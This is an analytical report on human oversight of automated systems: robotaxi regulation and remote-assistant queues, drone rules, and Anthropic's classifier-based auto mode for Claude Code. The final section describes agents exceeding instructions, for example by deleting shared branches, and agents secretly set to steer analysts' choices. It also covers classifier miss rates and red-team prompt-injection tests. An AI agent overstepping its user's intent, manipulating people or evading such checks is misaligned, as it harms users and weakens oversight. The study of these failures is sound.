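The 2026 rules drop the yearly disengagement reports that companies testing self-driving cars had to send the DMV. The reports gave the reason for each disengagement and the number of miles driven. A disengagement occurred when the car left autonomous mode because its technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over. For driverless cars, it meant switching off the technology because someone's safety required it.

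The California DMV argues that the count of deactivations revealed little about safety because companies had to report all of them, including routine and precautionary ones, so the figures partly reflected how cautious a company was. Commenters had also argued that reporting so many harmless events was a burden.

In a hypothetical example, two companies test identical software for 10,000 miles each. The first tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, and they do so 50 times, while the second tells its drivers to wait until they are sure, and they do so five times. Judged by the number of takeovers, the second company's software looks ten times better, even though its testing is more dangerous. A company that wants a low figure therefore has a reason to discourage its drivers from intervening.

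But the old definition, as the California State Assembly gives it, was narrower than the DMV described. It covered only deactivations where a failure was detected or safe operation required a takeover. If companies were also reporting routine deactivations, the DMV could have clarified the definition or asked them to mark which takeovers had been necessary.

Instead of disengagements, companies testing with a driver must now report each time the driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The reports are monthly and must give the time, place and cause. A company must report the failure even if its simulations predict that no crash would have followed.

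The argument against the change is that the word "malfunction" could exclude bad decisions by a car that is working properly. Suppose such a car starts to turn across the path of a cyclist, and the test driver brakes. The company may judge that nothing malfunctioned, in which case the takeover would not count as a system failure. It would not count as a hard-braking event either, because those reports cover braking by the automated system. If nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, the event might not appear in any of the monthly reports. Under the old definition, it would have been a disengagement because safety required the driver to take over.

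These takeovers were also evidence of how well drivers oversaw the system. Disengagement reports could not directly provide a catch rate because they mixed necessary takeovers with cautious ones, but they did include both. The new reports give a cleaner count of the malfunctions that drivers dealt with, but may omit the system's bad decisions that drivers corrected.

Companies testing without a driver in the car must file different reports from those testing with one. Every month they must report immobilisations, which are stops in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. They must state how long the stop lasted, what they tried in response, and whether the car was on rail tracks or in the way of an emergency vehicle.

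This fills a gap that critics had complained about. In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority asked another state regulator to reject Waymo's plan to offer commercial service throughout the city. It cited emergency calls about self-driving cars that had blocked traffic for minutes to hours, and argued that the reported cases were probably a fraction of the total. The California State Assembly notes that the DMV had learned of such stops, including those during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, only through social media and the news.

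Hard braking by test cars must also be reported, including braking for "no recognized object". Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour), at a rate above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The requirement applies only where the speed limit is 35 miles per hour or higher.

Companies must now report crashes of deployed cars as well as test cars to the DMV. Under the 2018 rules, a company with a deployment permit did not have to send the DMV crash data, though in practice the department received it and federal rules required companies to report crashes to the national regulator. The change therefore adds only a modest amount of information for now, but companies will still have to report to California in the same format if the federal government drops its requirement.

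None of the monthly reports under the testing rules covers how often a car asked for a remote assistant, how long the assistant took to answer, or how often the advice was wrong. A stop apparently doesn't count as an immobilisation if an assistant gets the car moving again by giving it a new route, although the form lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as a possible outcome. The state will therefore learn much more about what happens when remote assistance fails than about how well it normally works.

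### Which kind of weakening

The new text loosens some requirements and tightens others. The department removed the words that called for a test driver or remote operator to supervise a test car's driving continuously. It also accepts an ordinary licence from remote assistants, whereas remote operators needed one for the class of vehicle. But it made the power to stop the car compulsory, set detailed training duties and widened crash reporting.

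It is easier to establish that the duty has moved. In 2018, a person had to supervise the driving, either from the seat or remotely. In 2026, the manufacturer of a driverless car must have a system and process for monitoring it, and people can join the process when the system calls them. This is a move from remote supervision towards supervision by exception, although a company may still choose to have people watch all the time. To find out whether the monitoring works, an inspector would now have to test both the system that decides when to call someone and the person who answers.

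It is much harder to tell whether oversight has weakened in practice, partly because it may not have been strong before. The experiments on vigilance suggest that a remote operator who must continuously supervise a car that rarely errs will miss some of the errors, so a rule that requires such attention may have little practical effect.

One crash under the 2018 rules supports the same conclusion. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then moved off and dragged the person 20 feet. Somebody in the driver's seat would have had an obvious reason to keep the car still, but remote oversight did not prevent the second movement. A single crash can't show how often remote oversight catches errors, but it is a reason not to assume that good protection was lost when the old rules were replaced.

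The old duty to watch for failures remotely may have prevented some harm. Suppose that remote operators caught 30 per cent of the failures that a car did not report. If a company stops watching for them, the number that cause harm stays the same only if the cars now produce 30 per cent fewer such failures. Cars may well have improved by more than that since 2018. To show that this improvement makes up for the lost monitoring, a company would need to measure both the old catch rate and the fall in failures, and the California DMV asks for neither figure in its testing rules.

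### Cars without a steering wheel

In July 2026 the federal government approved robotaxis without steering wheels. The 2026 edition of California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* already allowed companies to deploy cars with no steering wheel or pedals. Such a car must meet federal safety standards or have a federal exemption from them, and it must also meet the state's general requirements.

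This changes little for an ordinary ride. Under California's definition, a robotaxi passenger has no role in operating the vehicle. Passengers who took the wheel might cause more crashes than they prevented.

The wheel matters more when something has gone wrong. If a conventional robotaxi stalls in a traffic lane, a police officer or company employee may be able to get in and drive it away. If the car has no manual controls, somebody must move it remotely, use an override system or call a tow truck. The California DMV requires remote staff to be able to let emergency officials move a car "if it is equipped with an override system", so officials can't count on a car having one. If the communication link has also failed, remote staff can't help, and the car can only do what it is programmed to do when it loses contact.

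Removing the wheel also makes it harder to go back to closer supervision. When a driverless car proves unsafe, the department can order the company to put a test driver or "support personnel" back on board. A test driver must sit where a person can drive the car, which is impossible in a car with no manual controls. The department could still require support personnel, but they would have no wheel or brake pedal.

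## One supervisor for many machines

A test driver watches one car, while a remote assistant is available to many and responds when one signals for help. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving companies how they use these assistants. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

The robotaxi company Waymo told the senator in a letter that it has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles for each assistant. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the same figures, dated 17 February 2026. Some vehicles will be parked or charging at any moment, so the number on the road per assistant is probably lower. Waymo treats its actual ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential.

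Waymo's assistants work from a shared pool. Each one answers a request, then waits for the next, which may come from any vehicle. No assistant monitors vehicles continuously or has a fixed group of 43 cars to look after. This is supervision by exception, and how soon a car gets help depends on how many others need it at the same time.

### When the requests arrive together

The request rates and handling times in this example are invented. If each request takes an assistant two minutes, seventy assistants can handle 2,100 requests an hour.

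| Requests per vehicle per hour | Requests from 3,000 vehicles per hour | Effect on 70 assistants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 600 | Busy 29% of the time |
| 0.7 | 2,100 | Busy all the time, with no slack |
| 2 | 6,000 | Backlog grows by 3,900 an hour |

The assistants' workload, as a share of their capacity, is *N* × *r* × *t* / *S*, where *N* is the number of vehicles, *r* the requests each makes per hour, *t* the hours each request takes and *S* the number of assistants. If the result is above 1, the backlog grows for as long as those conditions last. A car that asked for help after an hour at the highest rate in the table would wait almost two hours for its turn.

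The staffing ratio is 43 to one in all three rows, but assistants can be idle most of the day or face a queue of thousands.

Even an hourly average can mislead. If 1,500 cars ask for help in the same minute and no others ask that hour, the last car waits about 43 minutes, even though the assistants can handle 2,100 requests an hour. Such a surge almost never happens when cars get stuck for unrelated reasons, such as a fallen branch or a badly parked van. At 600 requests an hour, about 20 assistants would typically be busy, and chance alone would rarely push that number above 35. But a power cut, a flood or a faulty software update makes many cars need help at once. An average staffing ratio therefore doesn't show how well the company would cope with failures that have a common cause.

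An ordinary request probably takes less than two minutes. Waymo writes in its letter that the typical exchange lasts "only seconds" and that the car resolves most requests by itself before an assistant answers. At 20 seconds each, 70 people could handle 12,600 requests an hour and would clear 1,500 simultaneous ones in about seven minutes. But Waymo matches each request to an assistant certified for that type, so fewer than 70 may be able to take any particular one. Requests may also take longer in an emergency, when the street is full of people and the right answer is less obvious.

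Outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests doesn't matter for judging its driving system, since so many need no answer. That may be true of how well the cars drive, but estimating how long a car might wait requires both the number of requests and the time each takes.

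A company could shorten the queue by having its assistants answer faster, but hurried answers are more likely to be wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The office doesn't suggest that the assistant was rushed, but the case undermines the companies' assurance that a car will reject bad advice.

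Hiring enough assistants for the worst moment would be expensive. The company in the example would need 1,500 on duty, or one for every two cars, to answer all 1,500 simultaneous requests within two minutes. Zoox's letter to the senator describes a cheaper method. Zoox tracks how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, calls in more, transfers work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Reducing the fleet helps when a queue builds over an hour or two, but it helps less when the cars all stop within a few minutes, because they are already in the road.

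### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put traffic signals out across the city. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are taught to do. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the car would sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm its choice. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests in so short a time that a backlog formed, and cars stood still while they waited.

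The California State Assembly counts 1,593 Waymo robotaxi stops of two minutes or more during San Francisco's December power outage. Some accounts report more than 1,500 stalled cars, but one car could have stopped several times. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that officials later watched video of fire trucks and city buses stuck behind the robotaxis. One passenger told Fortune (2025) that he tried to reach customer support for about three minutes from a stationary car, then gave up and got out.

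Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the company take its cars off the streets. Waymo suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. A company spokesperson told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that Waymo staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars and that emergency workers moved two more.

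Thirty-one calls is a small number for a company of this size. At five minutes each, they would have taken about two and a half hours in total, spread over an evening and a night. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, Waymo explained that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline for emergency workers. The hotline was therefore slowed by the same event that led officials to call it.

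Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was young. This human check had, in effect, caused much of the trouble, and the company's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests rather than add people to answer them. It has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

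Removing the confirmation check may well be an improvement. If assistants nearly always confirmed what the car had already chosen, the check prevented few mistakes and held up a lot of traffic. But if they often corrected the car, removing the check could cause crashes at dark junctions. Waymo logs every interaction between an assistant and a car, so it must have records that would settle this, but it has not published how often a confirmation changed what a car did.

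The remedy is also specific to power cuts, and an earthquake or a flood could leave thousands of cars with a different problem that they can't solve. Waymo has made some broader changes. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, its representatives apologised and said the company had given its hotline staff more training, set up a way to handle the most urgent problems first and improved its ability to bring in staff during major incidents. They would not say how many people it had added, how many vehicles there were per operator, or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, later told KQED that Waymo's support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. Similarly, the invented queue has ample staff at 600 requests an hour and far too few at 6,000.

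In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre objected to treating the blackout as a freak event, saying that California "loses power all the time". In the same article, the safety researcher Philip Koopman proposed that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. Such a drill would measure how long cars and officials wait when many call at once, which the staffing figures can't measure.

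### Whether a safe stop is enough

The companies have a serious reply to worries about queues, which is that a car that can stop safely by itself does not need quick help from a person. Interiano says that if a specialist fails to respond to an Aurora truck for any reason, the truck's safety should not be affected, because it would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox likewise says that its assistants do not have to respond in real time to prevent a collision.

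This is a good argument about collisions, because a remote human can rarely act in time to prevent one, however few cars that person watches. For many failures, though, the car's automatic stop gives a remote assistant much more time, possibly minutes, to work out what to do.

But a stopped car can still do harm by blocking the way. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that during the blackout, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the outage. The day before the March hearing, another Waymo car blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. When a car blocks an ambulance, the intervention window depends on the patient's injury, even if the car itself can stand still safely.

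The reply also assumes that the car can get out of the way before it stops. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that the car may need an assistant's guidance to do that. During the blackout, many cars stopped at junctions or in traffic lanes. San Francisco's deputy fire chief told city supervisors that even when a human answers, that person may be unable to move the car. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but by February 2026 it had never used the tool outside training. As a last resort, Tesla can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, which can avoid the wait for someone to collect it.

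Waymo says that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. If that is right, the service may prevent far more harm than its stalled cars cause. But the comparison counts only crashes, so it leaves out the harm at issue here, such as an ambulance delayed behind a robotaxi. An oversight guarantee for these cars would need to treat collisions and blocked roads as separate failures, because a safe stop protects strongly against collisions but can also block the road.

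### Thirty seconds to answer

Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies with driverless cars to keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials whenever their cars are on public roads. According to the California State Assembly, a remote operations worker with situational awareness of the car must answer within 30 seconds. An official standing beside the car must be able to reach such a worker just as quickly through a two-way voice device. The state passed the law in 2024, more than a year before a dispatcher waited 53 minutes.

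If California had instead required one assistant for every 45 vehicles, and Waymo's staffing in December was similar to what it reported in February, the company would have complied throughout the blackout and the dispatcher would still have been on hold. A required response time is closer to a guarantee because it limits how long each caller waits, however many others are calling. The company has to work out how many people that takes, and any fire station can check compliance by timing its calls. The requirement for situational awareness also prevents a company from complying by having someone answer promptly who knows nothing about the car.

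The duty still falls short of a full guarantee. It limits the time to answer but not the time to clear the road, so a company could answer in ten seconds and leave its car in front of the ambulance for 40 minutes. It also doesn't apply to requests from the cars themselves, which caused the backlog. Prompt answers on quiet days are weak evidence of how quickly a company would answer on a night when half its fleet is stuck, so a regulator would learn more from an unannounced drill than from the monthly average response time.

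Keeping cars away from emergencies would reduce the need for calls. The same 2024 law lets officials send companies a message directing their cars to avoid an area. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments asked for their alerts to feed directly into Waymo's software, but the company would not commit to this at the March hearing.

California will also learn more about stoppages with a common cause, because the new immobilisation reports must state whether several of a company's cars stopped at the same time. On a night like 20 December, the reports would cover the 64 or so cars that people had to move, but probably not most of the 1,593 long stops.

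### Named supervisors in Germany and Britain

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a person to act as "technical supervisor" for vehicles that drive without a driver. When such a vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must bring itself to a low-risk stop, suggest a way forward and send the supervisor enough data to judge the suggestion. The supervisor decides whether to approve it. If the supervisor proposes a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out.

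The German supervisor must also switch off the driving system without undue delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary. After a low-risk stop, the supervisor must promptly contact the passengers and take any steps needed to keep traffic safe. This last duty goes beyond responding to the vehicle, because a stopped vehicle can endanger others. The Act does not limit how many vehicles one person may supervise. If thirty vehicles stop in the same minute, one supervisor must respond promptly to all of them but can only deal with one at a time.

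Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an organisation, the licensed operator, generally responsible for detecting and responding to problems on journeys with no "user in charge", meaning nobody in the vehicle who could be called on to drive. The Act leaves the detailed licensing requirements to regulations. Because the operator's duty includes detection, waiting for the car to call may not be enough if the car has failed to notice a problem. An operator can hire more staff or withdraw vehicles, which an individual supervisor usually can't.

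Both laws clarify who must answer for a failure. That gives companies a reason to provide enough staff, but a regulator would still need to test whether they had. The British licence seems the better place for that test, since the regulator could make passing it a condition of operating.

### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

US drone rules began with direct observation. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) Part 107, introduced in 2016, a commercial drone must generally stay within its pilot's sight, and the pilot is responsible for the flight. The sight requirement suits a roof inspection but not longer inspections, which CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* notes may stretch for dozens of miles. Individual waivers allow longer flights, but National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* describes them as few, complex to obtain and restrictive.

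In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules to allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. It sent the final version for White House review on 10 July 2026, and Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that its substance was not yet public. The rule was still under review on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*), so it was not in force at that date, and its final terms may differ from the 2025 proposal.

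The proposal moves responsibility from the pilot to the company. Each company would appoint an operations supervisor, whom the FAA, as quoted by the training provider Pilot Institute, calls "the final authority" on the safe operation of all its drones. A second role, the flight coordinator, is closer to a remote supervisor. AirData, which sells drone software, says each coordinator monitors several aircraft in real time and intervenes when necessary. Guides to the proposal disagree about whether every company needs a coordinator. SkyTrade's *Drone Law Expert Guide* says a flight needs one only if the manufacturer's operating instructions require it, which would let the manufacturer decide whether anyone has to monitor the flight.

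Because nobody would be watching the sky around the drone, the proposal relies on automated systems to keep aircraft apart. Data services would keep drones' planned routes from conflicting, and drones would detect crewed aircraft partly through the position signals those aircraft broadcast. In some circumstances, a crewed aircraft that broadcasts no signal would have to give way to the drone. Exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and flights over the most densely populated areas.

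The argument for this rule is that a drone can't reliably avoid an aircraft it can't detect, so the duty to give way should fall on the crewed aircraft's pilot, who can look outside. But a small drone is hard to see from a moving cockpit, and a pilot required to give way may never notice it. The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026. A later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones.

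A single cause can also disrupt many drones at once, and drones can't wait as long as a parked car. A coordinator might have 20 drones in the air when a storm arrives or the service that separates their routes fails. If the coordinator needs one minute to find each drone a landing place, the last one waits 19 minutes, and its battery may be empty by then. The drones would have to land themselves at places that somebody had chosen before take-off.

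## Replacing human approval of AI agents' actions with automated checks

A robotaxi asks a person for help only occasionally, but a coding agent on strict settings can ask its user for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, takes a programmer's request, such as "fix the login page", and decides which files to read and change and which commands to run on the programmer's computer.

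In manual mode, Claude Code stops before most steps that change files, run commands or use the network. It shows a permission prompt with the proposed action, which the user can approve or refuse. This puts the user in the loop. Auto mode hands most of these decisions to an automated check.

Anthropic first offered auto mode in late March 2026 to Team plan customers whose administrators approved it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began in auto mode from 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). On 22 October the company added that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on those plans the following week. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that interactive Claude Code sessions started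 in auto mode on every plan by 12 November, while scripted runs and a configuration for US health-privacy rules still started in manual mode. This oversight requirement is a company's default setting rather than a law, and users can switch back at any time.

### How the check decides

Claude Code first applies any rules that the user or employer has set, which can allow a particular command, forbid it or require the user's approval. It then allows actions that only read information. It also allows most edits to files inside the project, since programmers normally keep earlier versions and can undo a bad edit. Everything else goes to the classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to block the action.

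The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in tests in March, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of 10,000 actions from employees' sessions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4 per cent. In return for far fewer false alarms, Anthropic accepted a rise from 6.6 to 17 per cent in the share of real dangerous actions that got through.

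The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's proposed actions and the project's standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also does not receive the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read, which might contain hostile text. As a result, the classifier can lack context it needs to evaluate an action. For example, if the agent proposes to cancel a computing job by its number, and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

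When the classifier blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, so the classifier could block an agent nineteen times in a session before the prompts return, although the user gets a notification of most blocks.

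This fallback responds only to blocks, so if the classifier wrongly allows an action, neither count changes and no prompt appears. The fallback also requires someone to be present. In March, Anthropic ended an unattended run once it reached either limit. Under the newer rule in its September documentation, the blocked action still does not run, but the agent keeps working. An unattended agent can therefore reach the limit without anyone having to investigate why.

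### How users had already emptied the rule

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that its users, who approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, had largely stopped reviewing actions. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who must approve action after action stop paying close attention.

An approval rate of 97 per cent does not by itself prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of every 100 prompts if 97 were harmless. Users' settings are better evidence. As of June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5 per cent who allowed every command, and another 43 per cent whose rules were so broad that they had nearly the same effect. For example, a rule that lets the agent run any Python program lets it do almost anything, because the agent can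 write the program itself. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

By default, a person still had to approve each command, but the rule had weakened in practice because many users had arranged never to be asked.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain why the role is hard to keep up. The user has to supervise the agent while trying to finish a job. To judge one action properly, the user has to remember the agent's plan, know what it has already done and foresee the consequences, while the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. Mitchell and colleagues also apply Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to the users of agents, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They base this on a review of earlier research, some of it preliminary, and did not run an experiment.

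### The test with 1,053 people

For one study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

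The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

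The bottom row of the classifier's results matters most for anyone who wants to keep both safeguards, because it covers the 116 commands the classifier missed. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, people would have caught 13.6 per cent of these, or about 16, but they caught 6. Commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

Together, the person and the classifier stopped 943 commands, which raises the catch rate from 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone to 89.6 per cent. If their mistakes had been independent, the combined rate would still have been only about 90.5 per cent. The person adds little mainly because they catch few of the commands, and partly because they tend to miss the same ones as the classifier. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used, so the classifier's 116 misses may come from a few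 commands that appeared many times.

People also did worse as sessions went on, which fits older research on vigilance. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. Shorter sessions alone would not have made the testers good reviewers, because even early on they approved roughly five dangerous commands out of six.

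### How far the evidence can be trusted

Anthropic was studying its own product and announced the results alongside the decision they supported. The set-up probably also made people look worse than they are, because the testers were not working on their own code. They had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, and they knew less about it than an owner would. For example, someone who recognises the name of their company's live customer database has a reason to stop that a hired tester lacks.

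To match the classifier, owners would have to catch about six and a half times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. That seems unlikely for a programmer approving the eightieth prompt of the day, but it is quite possible for an engineer making one change to a critical system.

Anthropic's March tests offer weak evidence that owners notice some actions the classifier misses. The company had collected 52 real cases in which an agent tried to go further than its user wanted. Some were included because an employee had refused the action, and others because somebody flagged it later. The classifier let 17 per cent of the 52 through. The collection shows that at least some people were paying attention, but it can't be used to calculate how often people catch dangerous actions, because it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

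The classifier's own results depend heavily on the kind of failure.

| Test of the classifier | Cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exceeding their instructions in real sessions (March) | 52 | 17% |
| Simulated leaks of data (March) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands in the testers' prompts (August) | 1,053 | 11% |

Anthropic altered the classifier between March and August, so these rates are not strictly comparable, and 52 cases are too few for a precise estimate. Still, the classifier missed the real cases at the highest rate. Anyone quoting the 89 per cent in an oversight guarantee would need to add that it applies to clearly dangerous commands like those in the August test.

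The August test also leaves out false alarms. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and describes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But those blocks could equally be mistakes. At the March false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent per action, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one block (1 − 0.996²⁶). Someone would have to review the blocked actions to learn whether the blocks were useful.

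Anthropic's evidence from ordinary use has different weaknesses. The company took sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged, and had a model grade each one for harm and for whether the user had asked for the harmful action. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the harmful share falls even though users are no safer. People who had chosen auto mode by then may also have been doing different work. And since a model did the grading, any tendency it shares with the classifier to overlook a kind of harm would have made auto mode look safer than it was.

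Two outside companies worked with Anthropic to test the check against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found weaknesses, and after Anthropic made changes, Apollo tested again with material Anthropic had never seen. Over all of Apollo's tests, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Improvement on unseen material is good evidence that the changes work beyond the examples Anthropic was shown. Trajectory Labs tried to mislead the agent through material it reads while working, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But the same models resisted more than 99.9 per cent of attempts without the check, so there were very few attacks left for it to stop.

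In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepted that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval. But he noted that it let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation that it resists deliberate attacks. The 13.6 per cent figure needs independent confirmation just as much. If a university repeated the measurement with programmers working on their own projects, the results would settle much of the argument.

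### Reviewing plans instead of actions

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project and proposes a plan before it changes anything. Users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of requests to take a single action.

This is a reason to ask people to judge plans rather than individual commands. A plan comes once per task and reaches users while they are thinking about what they want. But users who reject a plan have not necessarily caught a failure, since they may want a different design or have changed their mind about the task. To find out how well people spot danger in plans, Anthropic would have to insert a dangerous step into some of them, as it did with the prompts.

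A plan may also leave out the step that does the damage. In a case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a project). The agent listed branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. "Delete old branches" would have looked fine in a plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would then do, an assumption that fails here.

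People can also engage with a plan and still follow the agent. In an experiment Anthropic published in October 2026, 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for farmers. Each analyst made four choices of method, and for each choice the researchers secretly set the agent to favour one of two reasonable options. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that the analysts chose the favoured option 86 per cent of the time, when about half would be expected without any influence. Analysts who already had a preference switched in 60 per cent of cases if the agent argued for the other option, and in 6 per cent if it agreed with them. Afterwards, 52 per cent of those surveyed felt the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

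Both options were defensible, so the analysts were not making errors. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* also notes that the study covered a single task with agents set to take sides. The study still weakens the case for relying on plan review, because a reviewer whom the agent can persuade is not fully independent of it. The classifier avoids this problem by never reading the agent's arguments.

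Mitchell and colleagues describe how plan review could get worse over time. Companies may use approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed plans, which would be harder to review. This is a prediction rather than an observed effect, but it suggests that companies should check separately whether reviewers notice faults before treating approvals as evidence of good plans.

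### The argument for replacing the person

Anthropic's case for auto mode can be written as five premises:

1. The purpose of approving each action is to stop harmful ones.
2. People who approve many actions stop few of the harmful ones.
3. The classifier stops far more of them, with few false alarms.
4. Keeping the person as well adds almost nothing.
5. The arrangement that stops the larger share of harmful actions is the better one.

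If all five conditions hold, the check should replace the person. There is good evidence that people have a low catch rate, at least when they click through prompts about unfamiliar code, and that the classifier does better on the same commands.

The person in Anthropic's test, who saw every prompt, added almost nothing, but someone who sees only a few well-chosen prompts might add more. Mitchell and colleagues want companies to treat expert attention as scarce. They suggest leaving routine checks to programs, grouping related actions for a single review, giving reviewers breaks, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers still notice them. They answer the objection that people will get used to agents, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns something to read, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise. Anthropic compared its classifier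 with poorly supported reviewers, and it has yet to be compared with well-supported ones. The testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when fresh, so better support would have to include knowledge of the project as well as rest.

Under the last premise, every harmful action is equally bad, but some may be far worse than others. In the test, the classifier alone stopped 800 commands and the person alone stopped 6. For the person to prevent more harm in total, those 6 would have to be on average more than 133 times as harmful as the 800. On an ordinary day, the commands that most programmers catch probably aren't that much worse. But losing a company's only copy of its customer records could easily be 133 times as bad as losing an afternoon's work, so whether the person prevents more harm depends on which harmful commands the classifier misses.

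A single classifier tends to repeat a mistake wherever the same situation arises, so one gap can let the same failure into thousands of projects. Programmers' mistakes vary more, and one may refuse a deletion that another approves. The agent and the classifier may also make the same mistake. In September the classifier ran by default on a model called Claude Sonnet 5, so for anyone using Sonnet 5 as the agent, one copy of the model was checking another. Giving the classifier different instructions and hiding the agent's explanations from it should make the two less alike, but they may still misread the user's words in the same way.

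In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. The user would know this immediately if asked, but a program has to infer it from a few words. Software can supply some missing context automatically, though what the user meant is harder to look up. Claude Code, for example, now checks for unsaved work before a command that might discard it, and checks whether code is about to go to a public or private place.

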